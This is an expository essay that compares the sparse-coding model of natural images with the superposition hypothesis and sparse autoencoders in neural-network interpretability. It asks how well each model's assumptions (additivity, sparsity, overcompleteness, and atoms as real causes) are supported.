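# Sparse Causes in Natural Images and Superposed Features in Neural Networks: How Well Supported Is Each Assumption?

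## What each model says about how its data arise

Sparse coding describes data as weighted sums of simple parts, with only a few parts weighted heavily in any one sum. Each part is called an atom, the set of atoms is the dictionary, and an atom's weight in one data point is its coefficient. Vision researchers developed the method in the 1990s on small patches of photographs. Dictionaries fitted to many such patches consist mostly of short, oriented, edge-like patterns. A natural reading is that these patterns are traces of causes in the scene, such as the border of a leaf or a change from one surface to another.

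In the 2020s, researchers in interpretability (the study of what trained neural networks compute internally) began applying the same method, dictionary learning, to activations, the vectors of numbers that a network's layers compute from an input. They look for atoms that match features, meaning properties of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The mathematics barely changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, notes that the method follows the template of classical sparse coding, with activations in place of images.

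The justification for assuming sparsity differs between images and networks. The assumption that a photograph has sparse causes is a claim about scenes and light. For networks, the usual argument relies on the superposition hypothesis, the claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions, and can do so because the features are rarely active together. That is a claim about what training does, and it could be false even if every claim about images were true. The image assumption is also open to question.

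### Images: a few causes plus noise

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of 256 brightness values, which one can write as a vector $I$. In the sparse coding model that list arises as

$$I = \sum_i a_i \phi_i + \varepsilon .$$

Each atom $\phi_i$ is a small picture the same size as the patch, $a_i$ is its coefficient in this patch, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The atoms stay the same from patch to patch while the coefficients change. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) started from the sum alone. *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999) added the Gaussian noise term explicitly.

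In a small example, a patch is a row of four pixels, with brightness measured relative to average grey. The dictionary contains a uniform patch (1, 1, 1, 1), a step in the middle (1, 1, −1, −1), and two fine steps (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). A bright surface that ends halfway across the row gives a coefficient of 3 on the middle step and 0 on everything else, so the noiseless patch is (3, 3, −3, −3). With noise of (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.1), the camera records (3.1, 2.8, −3.0, −2.9). All four pixels are far from zero, but a single cause, the middle step, accounts for nearly all of the patch.

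Nothing in the equation forces the coefficients to be sparse. That is a further assumption, and Olshausen and Field labelled it as a guess: "We conjecture that natural images have 'sparse structure'". It was an informed guess. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, argued that lines and edges depend on statistics of at least three pixels at once, so any method that looks only at correlations between pairs of pixels will miss them. Their alternative was to search directly for a dictionary that makes the coefficients sparse, by minimising a cost with two parts:

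$$E = \Big\| I - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. In their version, the penalty applies to each coefficient divided by its typical size. They tried $|a|$, $\log(1+a^2)$ and $-e^{-a^2}$ as the penalty $S$, and all three gave qualitatively similar dictionaries.

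### From a penalty to a prior

So far this is a recipe for a good code, with no story about where patches come from. George Harpur, whom Olshausen and Field thank in the workshop paper, pointed out that the cost has a probabilistic reading too. Suppose that nature draws each coefficient independently from a distribution $P(a_i)$, the prior, and then adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the sum. By Bayes's rule the probability of a set of coefficients given the patch is proportional to $P(I \mid a)\,P(a)$, and taking the negative logarithm gives

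$$-\log P(a \mid I) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\| I - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\|^2 - \sum_i \log P(a_i) + \text{constant}.$$

This is $E$ again, up to scale, if the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior. The coefficients that minimize $E$ are then the most probable ones. A Laplace prior, $P(a) \propto e^{-\theta|a|}$, gives the penalty $\theta|a|$, and a Cauchy prior, $P(a) \propto 1/(1+a^2)$, gives $\log(1+a^2)$. The third penalty levels off for large coefficients and matches no standard distribution.

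The Laplace and Cauchy distributions are both heavy-tailed. Their values fall near zero, and far from it, more often than those of a Gaussian with comparable spread. A Laplace variable with variance 1 falls within 0.1 of zero about 13% of the time and beyond 3 in either direction about 1.4% of the time, compared with about 8% and 0.3% for a Gaussian with the same variance.

A Gaussian prior is more common in statistics, but it would make the method fail here. If two perpendicular atoms describe a patch with coefficients (2, 0), rotating both atoms by 45 degrees changes the coefficients to about (1.41, 1.41). Both pairs reconstruct the patch equally well, so only the penalty can distinguish them.

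| Prior | Penalty | Cost of (2, 0) | Cost of (1.41, 1.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | absolute value | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Cauchy | log(1 + a²) | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| Gaussian | square | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The heavy-tailed priors favour the pair of atoms that lets one coefficient represent most of the patch, while the Gaussian prior does not distinguish between the pairs. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, give the general argument. The density of uncorrelated Gaussian variables with equal variance depends only on the length of the vector, so a rotation $R$ leaves it unchanged. If $\Phi$ is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, then $\Phi a = (\Phi R^{\top})(R a)$, so the dictionaries $\Phi$ and $\Phi R^{\top}$ produce exactly the same distribution of patches, and no amount of data can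 distinguish them. Lewicki and Olshausen reach the same conclusion by noting that a Gaussian prior with Gaussian noise makes the distribution of images Gaussian, which captures nothing beyond the covariance of the pixels.

If the coefficients are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the dictionary is square and invertible, and there is no noise, then the data determine the atoms up to order, sign and scale. The true dictionary can be recovered in this model because the heavy tails make the coefficients non-Gaussian.

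The independence assumption also matters, and it has less support. The penalty is a sum over atoms only because the prior is a product over atoms. The review *Independent component analysis* describes independence as a natural default when one does not want to assume any particular dependence, and adds that it can have a physical meaning when separate, non-interacting things create the components. But objects in a scene do interact, since near ones hide far ones. The dead leaves model, a rival account of images, starts from this fact and describes an image as opaque shapes that cover one another.

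The model does not fix the number of atoms. A dictionary is complete when it has as many independent atoms as the data have dimensions, and overcomplete when it has more. Olshausen and Field learned 192 atoms for patches of 256 filtered pixels in one experiment and 144 atoms for patches of 144 pixels in the other. Lewicki and Olshausen learned both a complete dictionary and one twice that size. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) describes the overcomplete case as especially interesting. In that case the atoms are not linearly independent, so many sets of coefficients reproduce the same patch. The sparsity requirement determines which set is used, which makes the coefficients a nonlinear function of the image. But overcompleteness is optional, and the four-pixel example above fits the model equally well with only four atoms.

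### Networks: many features in a narrow layer

For a network, the data point is the activation vector $h$. Its length $m$ is the width of the layer, and in many layers each entry is the output of one neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons stand for a single property of the input, but that this seems rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties.

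Their explanation has two steps. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, not necessarily to a neuron, and the contributions of active features add up:

$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i .$$

Here $f$ lists the values of $d$ features for one input, and the column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The activations depend linearly on the features, but the features can be very complicated functions of the input.

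The second step, the superposition hypothesis itself, adds that $d$ is larger than $m$ and that each feature is nonzero with only a small probability $p$. At most $m$ directions in an $m$-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular, so some of the $w_i$ must overlap. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, an error called interference.

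*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example. Three features are represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart: $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $w_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. If the first feature has the value 2 and the others are 0, then $h = (2, 0)$. The inner products of $h$ with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. A rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 2, 0 and 0, exactly the original feature values.

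If the first two features both equal 1, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87), the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same decoder returns each active feature at half its value. If all three equal 1, the vector is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. How much this matters depends on how sparse the features are. If each feature is active independently with probability 0.05, two or more are active together on roughly one input in 140, compared with half of all inputs when the probability is 0.5.

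*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition in a way that requires every feature in the set to overlap with at least one other and some decoder to recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. Whether a feature counts as recovered depends on the decoder. For example, Shi and colleagues store two on-off features on a single axis, one pointing up and one pointing down. When each feature is on with probability $p = 0.05$, a ReLU decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance, while no linear decoder explains more than 50%, however rare the features become.

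Superposition was meant to explain polysemantic neurons, but under this definition a network can have them without superposition. Suppose each of two neurons represents a different feature, and the code is then rotated by 45 degrees. The first feature now produces activations (0.71, 0.71) and the second (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the two directions are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere. Since we would expect polysemantic neurons both under superposition and in a network with one feature per dimension in rotated coordinates, they are weak evidence on their own that features outnumber dimensions.

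### How far the linear representation hypothesis reaches

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" up to December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. It separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong version is that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions. Counterexamples include the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week and the concentric layers in which some recurrent networks store the position of a token (a word or piece of a word). The weak version, that networks represent some features this way, has many supporting cases but is close to unfalsifiable. The survey finds that many papers invoke the hypothesis mainly to justify a linear tool, without testing it.

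Whether linearity holds also depends on which features are tested. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. A linear readout reached 62 to 75% accuracy when trained to tell white stones from black ones, and 99% when trained to tell "my" stones from "yours". The model did represent the board state linearly, but in terms of whose stones they were rather than their color. This makes failures of linearity hard to interpret, since a better list of features might always turn up.

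*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that are linearly represented, as in $h = Wf$, from features that a later layer can read linearly, and shows that the two requirements are not equally demanding. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) includes overcompleteness, near-perpendicular directions and sparsity in the linear representation hypothesis itself. Under that broader definition, evidence that features are represented as directions would also seem to show that there are more features than dimensions, so the narrow sense is safer.

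### Sparse autoencoders

In a trained network nobody knows $W$ or $f$. The usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network with one wide hidden layer, which researchers train to reproduce activations through a sparse code. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. In lightly changed notation, the encoder computes coefficients $g_i$ and the decoder rebuilds the activations from atoms $v_i$:

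$$g_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i v_i .$$

Training adjusts the encoder weights $u_i$, the atoms and the offsets $b_i$ and $c$ to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$L = \| h - \hat h \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i g_i \|v_i\| .$$

Without the factor $\|v_i\|$, training could shrink every coefficient and lengthen every atom to compensate, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

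The SAE loss has the same form as the image cost, but the coefficients are computed differently. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every data point, whereas an SAE makes a single pass through its encoder, which Mencattini and colleagues note may return a worse code. For example, suppose an SAE for the three-feature layer uses the true directions as both atoms and encoder weights, with no offsets. It encodes $h = (2, 0)$ as (2, 0, 0) and reconstructs it perfectly, so the loss is $2\lambda$. When the first two features are active, $h = (0.5, 0.87)$ and the coefficients are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder then returns only half the vector, giving a squared error of 0.25 and a loss of $0.25 + \lambda$. With small $\lambda$, a full optimisation over nonnegative coefficients would give a result close to the true (1, 1, 0).

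*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bayesian reading from the 1990s to SAEs and finds that the loss implies a prior in which the codes at different positions in a text are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Mencattini and colleagues make the same observation about vision models, where shuffling the patches of an image does not change the loss. Both groups report that real activations violate this assumption. Lewicki and Olshausen's image model has the same limitation, since it also treats patches as independent of one another.

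### Two meanings of "superposition"

Olshausen and Field call their image equation a "linear superposition" of basis functions, meaning a weighted sum of any number of atoms. In the network literature, "superposition" means having more features than dimensions. The four-pixel patch is a superposition only in the first sense, because it has four atoms for four pixels.

Prieto and colleagues add to the confusion by using "linear superposition" in a third sense, for superposed features that a linear decoder can recover. A reader who sees "superposition" in a well-tested model of images may think that evidence for the weighted sum also supports the network hypothesis. "Linear sum" is a safer name for the operation in the image papers.

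### Five claims

Five separate claims are in play, and the two models do not need the same ones.

| Claim | Sparse coding of images | Superposition in networks |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity: the parts combine in a weighted sum | Needed | Needed |
| Sparsity: few parts are active at a time | Needed | Needed |
| Overcompleteness: there are more parts than dimensions | Optional | Needed by definition |
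| Compression: training pushed the encoder to fit many parts into little room | Does not apply | The proposed reason for overcompleteness |
| Reality: the recovered atoms are the real parts | Needed to read atoms as causes | Needed to read atoms as the network's features |

Additivity looks better motivated in networks than in images. Light from a hidden surface does not add to the light from the surface in front of it. Elhage and colleagues observe that networks do most of their computation with linear maps. Directions that add are a natural format for such maps. This is a reason to expect linear representations, but not a conclusive one, as the circular representation of the days of the week shows.

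The network model requires a stricter form of sparsity than the image model. In the image model, a coefficient drawn from a Laplace distribution is usually small but almost never exactly zero, while a network feature with $p = 0.01$ is exactly zero on 99% of inputs. The three-feature example relied on exact zeros to avoid interference, and many small nonzero values would interfere with every readout. Heavy tails alone can therefore support the image model's sparsity assumption, but they are not enough to support the network model's.

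Only the superposition hypothesis requires overcompleteness. An image model with a complete dictionary is still a sparse coding model. But if a layer of width $m$ held $m$ features or fewer, the superposition hypothesis would be false for that layer, even if $h = Wf$ held, the features were sparse, and an SAE found useful directions. Evidence for superposition would have to come from the number of distinct features the activations carry, not from the size of an SAE's dictionary, which is set in advance. Templeton and colleagues, for example, chose dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million atoms.

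In a camera, optics fixes how surfaces become pixels, and no training process adjusts the lens to fit more into a patch. Lewicki and Olshausen do consider compression, but they use it to judge a dictionary by how few bits it needs to encode patches that already exist. In a network, the process that produces the data may itself be a product of compression. Elhage and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which representing one more useful feature lowers the training loss, but the interference it causes raises the loss again. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) turns this into a definition, under which superposition begins once a layer encodes more than it could hold without interference.

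This pressure is a proposed cause of overcompleteness, but either can occur without the other. A random matrix $W$ with more columns than rows satisfies the equation without any training. A network under pressure might instead drop the less useful features, as the small networks of Elhage and colleagues do when features are often active together. A layer with room to spare is under no pressure. Until someone measures how crowded a given layer is, we can say only that this pressure may apply to it.

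Most users of dictionaries care most about the last claim, that the recovered atoms are the real parts, but a low value of the objective does not establish it. A dictionary can encode images very well, and its atoms can even resemble the receptive fields of neurons in visual cortex, without those atoms being causes of anything. For networks, Shi and colleagues distinguish recovering the values of features from identifying their directions, and both of these from showing that the network uses them. The sparsest code can also be wrong, as in the three-feature layer, where $h$ equals $-w_3$ when the first two features are active. If coefficients may be negative, as in the image model, then a coefficient of −1 on the third atom reproduces the vector perfectly at half the penalty of the true code, so the sparsest description uses only the feature that is absent. An SAE avoids that error because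 its coefficients cannot be negative, but it can still fail when features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. If the first two features always appear with equal values, the data contain only the direction $w_1 + w_2$, and a perfect fit returns one atom where the network has two features.

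## What is known of the causes from outside the data

We know a lot about what produces a photograph without fitting a dictionary to any data, because people can walk into the scene, touch the surfaces and switch off the lamp. We have no comparable way to learn what the parts of a network's activations should be. In one special case we can partly work these out from a mathematical model of text, and we have full access to the network's weights.

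### How a scene becomes an image

A pixel records the light that arrives from one direction, and that light comes from the nearest opaque surface along the line. For a matte surface the brightness is roughly a product,

$$I(x) = \rho(x)\,E(x),$$

where $\rho$ is the reflectance (the fraction of light that the surface sends back) and $E$ is the illumination, which depends on the lamps, on the tilt of the surface and on anything that stands in the way. *Color improves edge classification in human vision* divides the main causes of edges along the same line. Occlusions and changes of reflectance or texture are changes of material, while shading, cast shadows and highlights are changes of illumination.

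Suppose a white card that reflects 80% of the light stands in front of a grey wall that reflects 20%. In full light of strength 1, the border between them is a step in brightness from 0.8 to 0.2. If a shadow then cuts the light on half of the card to a quarter, the shadow's border is also a step from 0.8 to 0.2. A sparse code would describe image patches of the two borders with the same atom and the same coefficient, although the first border is the edge of an object and the second is only a change in the light falling on the card.

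Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\log I = \log\rho + \log E$, so a shadow and a painted line that cross add up in an image of log brightness. No similar transformation makes occlusion additive. Suppose a row of four pixels shows a background of brightness 1, a leaf of brightness 5 over the second and third pixels, and a nearer leaf of brightness 2 over the first and second. The camera records (2, 2, 5, 1). If the leaves were transparent sheets whose light added up, it would record (3, 8, 6, 1). One can still write the recorded row as a weighted sum, for instance with an atom for the one visible pixel of the far leaf. But that visible piece changes shape whenever the near leaf moves, so the atom describes a particular overlap of the two leaves.

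### Why most small patches are simple

Objects take up space, so two neighbouring pixels usually fall on the same one. A filter whose weights sum to zero, such as the difference between two neighbours, gives a response near zero inside a uniform surface. Where a border crosses the filter, the response can be as large as the contrast between the two surfaces. We should therefore expect images of opaque objects to produce mostly small responses, with rare large ones.

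A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose two neighbouring pixels fall on the same surface with probability $q$, each surface has one uniform brightness, and the brightnesses of different surfaces are drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 1. The difference between the two pixels is then exactly 0 with probability $q$, and otherwise Gaussian with variance 2. Its kurtosis (the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, for a variable with mean zero) is $3/(1-q)$, which is 30 when $q = 0.9$, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Since the brightnesses themselves are Gaussian, the heavy tail comes entirely from surfaces covering more than one pixel.

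Pitkow (2010), in *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion*, calculated how often a group of nearby points falls on one, two or more objects. If $u$ is the largest distance between the points and $r$ is the size of the smallest object, the probability that the points fall on $k$ objects scales as $(u/r)^{k-1}$ when $u$ is much smaller than $r$. When $u$ is a tenth of $r$, borders between two objects are about ten times rarer than plain surface, up to a constant factor. T-junctions, where one contour ends against another and three regions meet, are about ten times rarer than those borders.

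The claim that a patch contains few surfaces is empirical, and its truth depends on how cluttered the scene is and how far away the camera stands. It should hold for walls but not for grass. In a photograph of a lawn, the smallest object may be narrower than a pixel, and a patch of 16 by 16 pixels may hold dozens of surfaces.

Measurements on real photographs link the large responses to occlusion. *Occlusions and their relationship with the distribution of contrasts in natural images* reports that the frequency of a contrast falls exponentially with its size, and that the probability of finding an occluding border at a point rises to one as the contrast there increases.

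### The dead leaves model

The dead leaves model is a procedure for generating images that fit this description. Georges Matheron introduced it in 1968 for the study of materials, and Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001) adapted it to photographs in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*. The model adds shapes of random size, position and brightness to a canvas one at a time until no background is left. Each new shape goes underneath the earlier ones, so that only its uncovered part shows.

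Shrinking natural images leaves their statistics nearly unchanged. The model has this property only if the density of object sizes satisfies $f(r) = \sigma^3 f(\sigma r)$ for every scaling factor $\sigma$, which gives $f(r) \propto r^{-3}$. This law needs a smallest size, because otherwise microscopic objects would cover everything, and a largest size, because otherwise a single object would almost always fill the frame.

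For two points a distance $x$ apart, the probability of seeing brightnesses $a$ and $b$ is a mixture:

$$K(a,b,x) = P_{\text{same}}(x)\, f(a)\,\delta(a-b) + \big[1-P_{\text{same}}(x)\big]\, f(a)\, f(b).$$

Here $f$ is the density of brightnesses (not of sizes), and $\delta$ forces the two values to be equal. Either both points lie on the same object and have the same brightness, or they lie on different objects and their brightnesses are independent. The calculation with $q$ above is a special case of this formula.

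Lee, Mumford and Huang generated 1,000 images from disks with radii between an eighth of a pixel and 2,048 pixels. They computed each image at 16 times the final resolution and averaged it down, as a sensor would. They compared these images with about 4,000 photographs from Holland and 214 from around Bristol.

The simulated images closely matched the photographs on most measures. For differences between neighbouring pixels, a density proportional to $e^{-|x/s|^{\alpha}}$ fitted both sets well, with $\alpha = 0.68$ for photographs and 0.78 for the simulated images. (A Laplace distribution has $\alpha = 1$, a Gaussian has 2, and lower values mean heavier tails.) Shrinking the images by factors of 2, 4 and 8 hardly changed the shape of the histogram of these differences. In photographs, joint histograms of pairs of simple filters have angular contour lines, with corners that correspond to features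 such as T-junctions. The simulated images had corners in the same places, whereas a Gaussian model gives only ellipses.

However, at distances beyond about a tenth of the image width, photographs have a trend that the simulation lacks, which may come from the sky. Photographs also have more horizontal and vertical structure than a world of disks can have. Elliptical leaves matched vegetation better, and squares matched man-made scenes better, so some of the simulation's success depends on the choice of shapes.

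The model takes its distribution of brightnesses from photographs and its law of sizes from the observed scale invariance, so part of the agreement does not count as prediction. The angular histograms were not built into the model, so they are the best evidence that it is at least partly right.

Averaging light over each pixel's area also matters. Pitkow shows that the distribution of brightness differences between infinitely small points has a narrow peak and a broad hump, unlike the histogram of a photograph. A real pixel collects light over an area, so its value is the sum of each visible object's brightness times its visible area within the pixel. The number of objects is random and their visible areas follow a power law. Sums of this kind tend towards a two-sided exponential distribution instead of a Gaussian.

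Opaque surfaces give a physical reason for the heavy tails that sparse coding relies on. But they produce those tails without any linear sum of independent causes, so the tails don't show that images arise from such a sum. Lee, Mumford and Huang call models based on linear sums a good first approximation, but object that these models fail to capture T-junctions and contours that an occluding object has broken into pieces.

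### What an edge is evidence of

Olshausen, a founder of sparse coding, lists "Sparse, linear causes (edges)" and "3D/occlusion (surfaces)" as separate image models in *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, a set of tutorial slides on the visual cortex. The separation is sensible because a surface is a physical thing that stays where it is when the camera moves, while an edge is a change in brightness that several different events in a scene can cause.

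The vision scientist David Marr listed four such events in 1982, and Pu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *RINDNet*, used them to label the edges in 500 photographs by cause. Depth edges arise where one surface ends in front of another, normal edges where a surface changes direction, reflectance edges where the material or paint changes, and illumination edges at shadows, highlights and light sources. Only about 2% of edge pixels needed more than one label. Two annotators' labels overlapped by 0.92 to 0.97 for the four kinds, where 1 is perfect. The second annotator checked and supplemented the first one's work, so two people working separately would probably agree less.

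People can usually name the cause of an edge when they see the whole photograph, but they still need conventions. Pu and colleagues count the outlines inside a painting as reflectance edges, whatever the painting depicts. They also count the border between a window and the wall of a distant building as a reflectance edge, because the step in depth is small compared with the distance to the camera.

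Observers sorted edges that the Canny detector, a standard algorithm, had found in natural scenes. They classified about half of the edges as occlusions. Of the rest, they attributed 58% to a change of surface, 33% to reflectance and 9% to cast shadows.

These proportions depend on which images are used and how the edges are picked out. DiMattina, Burnham and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues*, point out that earlier work of this kind used a fairly limited set of images. Bansal, Kowdle and colleagues, in *Which Edges Matter?*, got a very different answer from 46 computer-rendered scenes, where the cause of every edge is known. Most of the edges that standard detectors found in those scenes came from the textures of objects. Sheng, Wilder and Walther (2021), in *Where to draw the line?*, had people trace the important contours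 in 18 photographs. The lines that most people drew contained more occlusion boundaries than the lines that few people drew. A detector that responds to every brick and blade of grass samples a different population of edges than a person who traces objects.

A small image patch often doesn't contain enough information to identify its cause. DiMattina and colleagues cut 40-by-40-pixel patches around hand-labelled shadow edges and occlusion edges and trained classifiers to tell them apart. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier using only contrast was right nearly 70% of the time, and one using a bank of localized, oriented filters, much like the atoms that sparse coding learns, was right nearly 80% of the time. The best human observers did about as well as the filter bank. That classifier used the whole bank at once, so a single active atom would presumably reveal less.

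The detector that Pu and colleagues trained on their labels had the same difficulty. The scores below combine the share of true edges found with the share of detections that were correct, with a maximum of 1.

| Kind of edge | Event in the scene | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | One surface ends in front of another | 0.70 |
| Normal | A surface changes direction | 0.49 |
| Reflectance | Material or paint changes | 0.48 |
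| Illumination | A shadow, highlight or light source | 0.28 |
| All four merged | Any of these | 0.80 |

Detecting an edge is much easier than identifying its cause. This difference may be partly due to the small number of training examples for rarer kinds of edge. Even so, an edge-like atom indicates at best that one of several possible causes is present. Knowledge from outside the data supports the claim that a few surfaces account for most small patches, but it gives much less support to the claim that each learned atom corresponds to one cause.

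### No physics names the features

Neural networks have no counterpart to the leaf or lamp that helps produce an image and can be observed independently of it. Elhage and colleagues state that they have no ground truth for features, and they offer three working definitions without committing to any.

On the broadest definition, a feature is any function of the input, and researchers test whether a layer represents it by training a readout for it. This definition makes the number of features meaningless. If a linear readout can recover "cat" and "car" from a layer, others can recover cat plus car, cat minus car, and every other linear mixture. Even a layer of width two would then have infinitely many features, and superposition would be true of every layer by definition. Elhage and colleagues set this definition aside because cat and car seem to be features in a way that their mixtures are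 not.

Features could instead be defined as the properties that people can understand. To test this, one group might describe the inputs that strongly activate a direction, and a second group might use the description to predict the direction's activity on new inputs. An advantage of this test is that a direction can fail it, but the result depends on the people as well as the network. A network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure that no one has noticed yet, and the definition would exclude it. Conversely, as Shi and colleagues note, a network need not use a feature that people can describe well.

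Elhage and colleagues wrote with a stranger definition in mind, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is "slightly circular", but it suggests an experiment. One could train networks of increasing width on the same data, with several random starts at each width, and look for a neuron that responds only to the property. If nearly every network beyond some width has one, the property counts as a feature. Curves seem to pass this test, since curve detectors turn up reliably in sufficiently sophisticated vision models.

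A failure is harder to define. If no neuron for sarcasm appears at a width of 10,000, one may still appear at 100,000. A wider network might also split "dog" into forty breeds, so that the neuron for dogs disappears again. The experiment would make sense only in layers where single neurons are meaningful, usually because a nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Word embeddings (the vectors that represent single words) have no such nonlinearity, and their coordinates are arbitrary. Finally, a dedicated neuron in a large network does not show that a small network represents the same property at all.

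### A case with a theory: the senses of a word

For neural networks, the closest equivalent to physics comes from work on word embeddings. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) used a model of how text arises to derive what the vector for a word with several meanings contains. For example, "tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match.

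In their model, each short window of text has a topic, a vector $c$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Every word $w$ has a vector $v_w$, and the writer picks each word in the window independently with probability

$$\Pr[w \mid c] = \frac{e^{c\cdot v_w}}{Z_c},$$

where $Z_c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Words whose vectors point the same way as the topic are the likely ones.

Now estimate the topic in two ways. If we know only that the window contains $w$, the average topic is a fixed matrix times $v_w$. If we know all $n$ words, it is another fixed matrix times the sum of their vectors. (Both steps need an assumption about how $Z_c$ grows with the length of $c$.) Averaging the second estimate over all windows that contain $w$ must give the first. It follows that

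$$v_w \approx A\,\big(\text{average vector of the words around } w\big),$$

with the same matrix $A$ for every word.

The result about senses then follows from averaging. Suppose a body of text uses "tie" 300 times for clothing and 100 times for a drawn match. The average context of "tie" is three parts clothing context to one part match context, and multiplying by $A$ preserves these proportions. So $v_{\text{tie}} \approx 0.75\,v_{\text{clothing}} + 0.25\,v_{\text{match}}$, where $v_{\text{clothing}}$ and $v_{\text{match}}$ are the vectors the two senses would have received if each were a separate word.

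Arora and colleagues tested this with artificial ambiguity. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both members of each pair with one made-up word, and trained embeddings on the altered text. The vectors of the original words served as the known senses. With 10 pairs, the cosine between the predicted and trained vectors of the made-up word was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was about 0.75. That is far above chance in 300 dimensions, but even with 10 pairs the squared error was around 30% of the squared length of the prediction.

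For real words, they built sense vectors from the definitions and example sentences in WordNet, a lexical database. The cosine between a word's vector and the space spanned by its sense vectors was between 0.72 and 0.76.

To find word senses without a lexicon, Arora and colleagues used sparse coding, which represented each word as a combination of at most five of about 2,000 atoms. Many atoms have an obvious subject, such as orchestras, horse racing or the parts of a cell. About 100 looked meaningless, and Arora and colleagues suspect that these capture the effects of grammar and very common words, which their model of text leaves out. The last one or two of a word's five atoms were often mistakes.

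This is a real derivation of additivity, which is rare in the literature on networks. The senses add up because a word's embedding averages over all its uses, so the derivation doesn't cover the activations that a modern language model computes for a single sentence. Those are not averages over a body of text, and "tie" normally has only one sense in any one sentence. The theory also gives no reason to expect a finite list of sparse causes, since its topics come from a continuous Gaussian and nothing singles out 2,000 of them. The sparse dictionary is an additional guess, supported by how sensible most of its atoms look and by runs from different random starts, which found many of the same atoms.

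### Many rare things

The usual argument for sparse features is based on the variety of the world rather than on physics. Elhage and colleagues observe that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head, and that most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. They add that the number of potentially useful features is enormous. They cite Olshausen's work on natural images for the sparsity, so this part of the case for networks draws directly on the case for images.

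The claim that most properties are rare is plausible as a description of the world, because there are many possible properties and only a few apply at a time. If a word in context has on average 50 notable properties out of a million possible ones, then the average property applies to one word in 20,000.

But how rare something is depends on how we describe it. "Refers to Martin Luther King" is rare, "refers to a person" is fairly common, and "is in English" may hold for most of a training set. Rare things are also not independent. A text that mentions King is far more likely than others to mention Selma or civil rights, and features interfere only when they are active together.

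The argument from the world to the network is weaker. Even if there are a million rare things worth knowing about, the network may ignore most of them, because each improves its predictions only slightly. It may also describe them with shared properties, so that Martin Luther King Jr. is a person, American, a clergyman and a figure of the 1960s. Twenty yes-or-no properties can distinguish a million things ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576), and twenty features fit into twenty dimensions without overlap. A network that answers questions about a million people must have different activations for different people, but it need not have a direction for each person.

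A defender could fairly reply that such neat codes are unlikely, since a person's biography does not follow from a few general traits and the network has to recall the details somehow. This makes it likely that networks use a great many features, but no survey of the world's contents can show that they use more features than this layer has dimensions.

### Open weights

However, if features are whatever the network computes with, they should be easier to establish than the causes of an old photograph. The scene behind the photograph can no longer be examined, whereas researchers can read every weight in a network, run it on any input, change any activation and observe the effect on the output.

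Shi and colleagues describe parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a network's trained weights into components. They also grade claims about features on a six-level scale. A successful readout can support the claim that a property is present in the activations, which is near the bottom of the scale. Explaining the network's computation is near the top. This requires intervening on the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes, which is not possible with a photograph.

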